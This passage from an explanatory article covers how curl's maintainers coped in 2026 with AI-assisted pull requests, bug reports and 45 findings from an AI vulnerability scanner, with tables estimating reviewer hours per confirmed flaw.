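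The move has made curl harder to measure. Reports now sit among ordinary issues, and by December Stenberg was finding them harder to count.

#### Two pull requests each

In January Stenberg wrote that AI-generated pull requests were not a problem for curl, because about 200 automated jobs test each change and nobody needs to look at one until it passes. By October the tests were no longer enough, since they can't show whether contributors can discuss their changes. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 describes a steep rise in AI-assisted changes over the previous month, many with long generated explanations that the contributors seemed not to understand. curl used GitHub's limit feature to cut the number of pull requests each person may have open to two, whether or not they use AI.

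### Forty-five findings in one email

Since Anthropic's tool had found the serious flaw, Dymond signed curl up for the company's free scanning service at the end of October. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg filed them on GitHub over several days so that his colleagues would not face them all at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

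| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed security flaw, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Plain bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, or 91 percent, compared with about 58 percent for ordinary reports in 2026. It was much worse at rating how serious the problems were. The one finding it rated medium severity turned out to be low. The fix proposed in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with a version that had the vulnerability it described. The team has also been raising its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw, so the 11 percent would probably have been higher under the spring's rules.

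Most of the bugs were theoretical. No user had ever run into them, and some needed combinations of options that nobody is likely to choose. Fixing them improves curl but competes with work that users have asked for. On 18 November, 11 were still unfixed. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Another 25 arrived in early December, all rated low, and the team postponed them until after the 9 December release, which was due to fix 19 flaws (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026).

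### The cost of a confirmed flaw

Dividing reports by confirmed flaws gives the number of reports the team had to read for each confirmed flaw. The last column applies the formula for reviewer time per good item, assuming each report takes three to four people an hour each, or about 3.5 hours in total.

| Stage | Reports | Confirmed as flaws | Reports read per flaw | Hours per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
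| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 6.5 | 23 |
| 2025, the slop | two to four a week | under 5% | over 20 | over 70 |
| February 2026, on GitHub without a bounty | 8 | 1 | 8 | 28 |
| Spring 2026, back on HackerOne | about seven a week | 15–16% | about 6.5 | 23 |
| November 2026, Anthropic's scanner | 45 | 5 | 9 | 32 |

By this measure curl was back to normal in spring 2026, while Stenberg was describing unprecedented pressure on the project. The team was reading far more reports. At 3.5 hours each, two reports a week in mid-2025 took seven hours, and seven a week took about 25. Ten a day would take 245 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs. The team has six people, and only some of them work on curl full time.

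The assumption of 3.5 hours per report is also too low for 2026. In his October slides, Stenberg estimates hours to days per issue and notes that better reports take longer. These reports are often hundreds of lines long, and maintainers can't dismiss them by pointing to a function that doesn't exist. If the average report took three times as long as before, maintainers would spend about 68 hours per confirmed flaw, nearly as many as at the height of the slop.

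The formula also counts every confirmed flaw as equally valuable. By December 2026, curl had published 69 flaws that year and had 19 more waiting, about as many in total as the 87 its bounty turned up in almost seven years. Nearly all were of low or medium severity. Each fix makes users safer, but the team now spends most of its time on flaws that will probably never hurt anyone, partly because the serious flaw in September came through the same inbox.
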